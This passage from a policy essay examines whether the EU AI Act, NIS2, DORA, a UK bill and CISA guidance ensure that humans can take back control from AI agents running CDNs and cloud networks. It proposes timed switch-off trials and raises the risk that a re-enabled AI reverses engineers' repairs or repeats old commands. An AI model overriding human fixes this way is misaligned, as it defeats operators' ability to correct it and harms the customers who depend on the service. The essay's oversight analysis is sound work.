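The duties also start later than the EU first planned. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for critical infrastructure and several other areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one as published. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that systems in use before the new date will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those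 used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, so whether they stay exempt may depend on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

A larger gap comes from the definition of "high-risk". In infrastructure, the Act applies the label to AI that serves as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly, with two conditions:

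- The AI system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, against risks that would injure people or damage property.
- The organisation using it must be one that an EU country has formally identified as a critical entity. Cloud, CDN and DNS companies can be on that list, but the list of services leaves out the root name servers.

Under this reading, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, while one that optimises the network is not. The draft also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. An agent with full control of a CDN's routes could cut off millions of people without damaging any equipment, but it would probably fall outside the definition unless it also did something like managing the fire alarms. Adding human approval would not change its classification, which depends on what the system is for.

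The Commission reasons that losing a service is not in itself physical harm. That makes sense for an AI tool that forecasts traffic, but it is less convincing for a system that makes changes itself, given that some British hospitals cancelled operations during Microsoft's outage. According to the Act's introduction, the purpose here is to prevent failures that endanger life at large scale and disrupt social and economic activity. The guidelines are not binding, and the definition could still change, since the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

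### Resilience rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

Older rules on resilience apply to network and cloud companies whatever tools they use. The EU has the NIS2 directive, which covers the security of essential services, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and their technology suppliers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend its existing rules. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls industrial processes.

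| Rule | Whom it covers | What would help people take control back | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Human oversight and a way to stop the system | Most AI that manages routes or settings, on the draft reading |
| NIS2 | Cloud, DNS, CDN and telecom companies, among others | Backups, disaster recovery and crisis management; a first warning of significant incidents within 24 hours | Whether the recovery plan works without the AI operator |
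| DORA | Financial firms, with direct supervision of their most critical technology suppliers | Yearly tests of continuity plans, and plans for leaving an important supplier | Customers outside finance |
| UK bill, as introduced | Adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT | Security duties and faster incident reports | Any specific duty to run without AI |
| CISA guidance | Operators of industrial equipment | Human oversight and ways to fail safely | Voluntary, and not written for CDNs or internet routing |

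NIS2 probably matters most for an AI operator, because an outage counts as an incident whether an engineer or an AI agent caused it. A company that handed its network to an AI system would still need a recovery plan. But it could meet that general requirement without ever rehearsing the loss of the AI system, and the plan might even rely on that system to carry out the recovery.

The British bill could apply to vendors more directly. It defines a managed service partly by the supplier's access to the customer's systems, and a vendor that hosts an agent with live credentials for many companies might well meet that definition. No US federal law specifically requires a cloud or network company to show that it can operate without its AI system.

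### Timed trials with the AI switched off

An operator could test whether its staff can take over by turning off the AI system and timing how long they take. The first trials would use an isolated copy of the network. Later trials could use one region of the live network when traffic is low, with another region ready to take its traffic. The staff on duty should not know the date, and in some trials the organisers should disable the usual login service so that engineers have to use their emergency "break-glass" access.

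The organisers would record how long the staff took to notice a planted fault, get in, remove the AI system's write access and make their first correct repair. They should then let the trial continue, because staff who seem to be coping in the first hour could be overwhelmed by the next morning. For example, if 40 faults arrive each hour and the staff can repair 30, the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 240 after a day.

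In some trials, the engineers should also work without the AI system's logs and summaries, which might be unreliable in a real emergency. At the end, they would turn the system back on and check whether it repeated old commands or reversed their repairs.

Operators would object that such trials put customers at risk, which is a serious concern for the largest services. But Facebook's storm drills took whole regions offline, so a large company can do this with care. A regulator could require the trials and publish the results in broad bands. Customers would learn more from those results than from a certificate that a plan exists, and attackers would get little help from them.

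One successful trial would be weak evidence about later years, after experienced staff had left and the network had changed. The operator should repeat the trial at least once a year with similar faults, and include engineers hired since the AI system took over. If a team could run the service for three days in the first year but only six hours in the third, managers would know how much skill was being lost while they still had people who could teach it.
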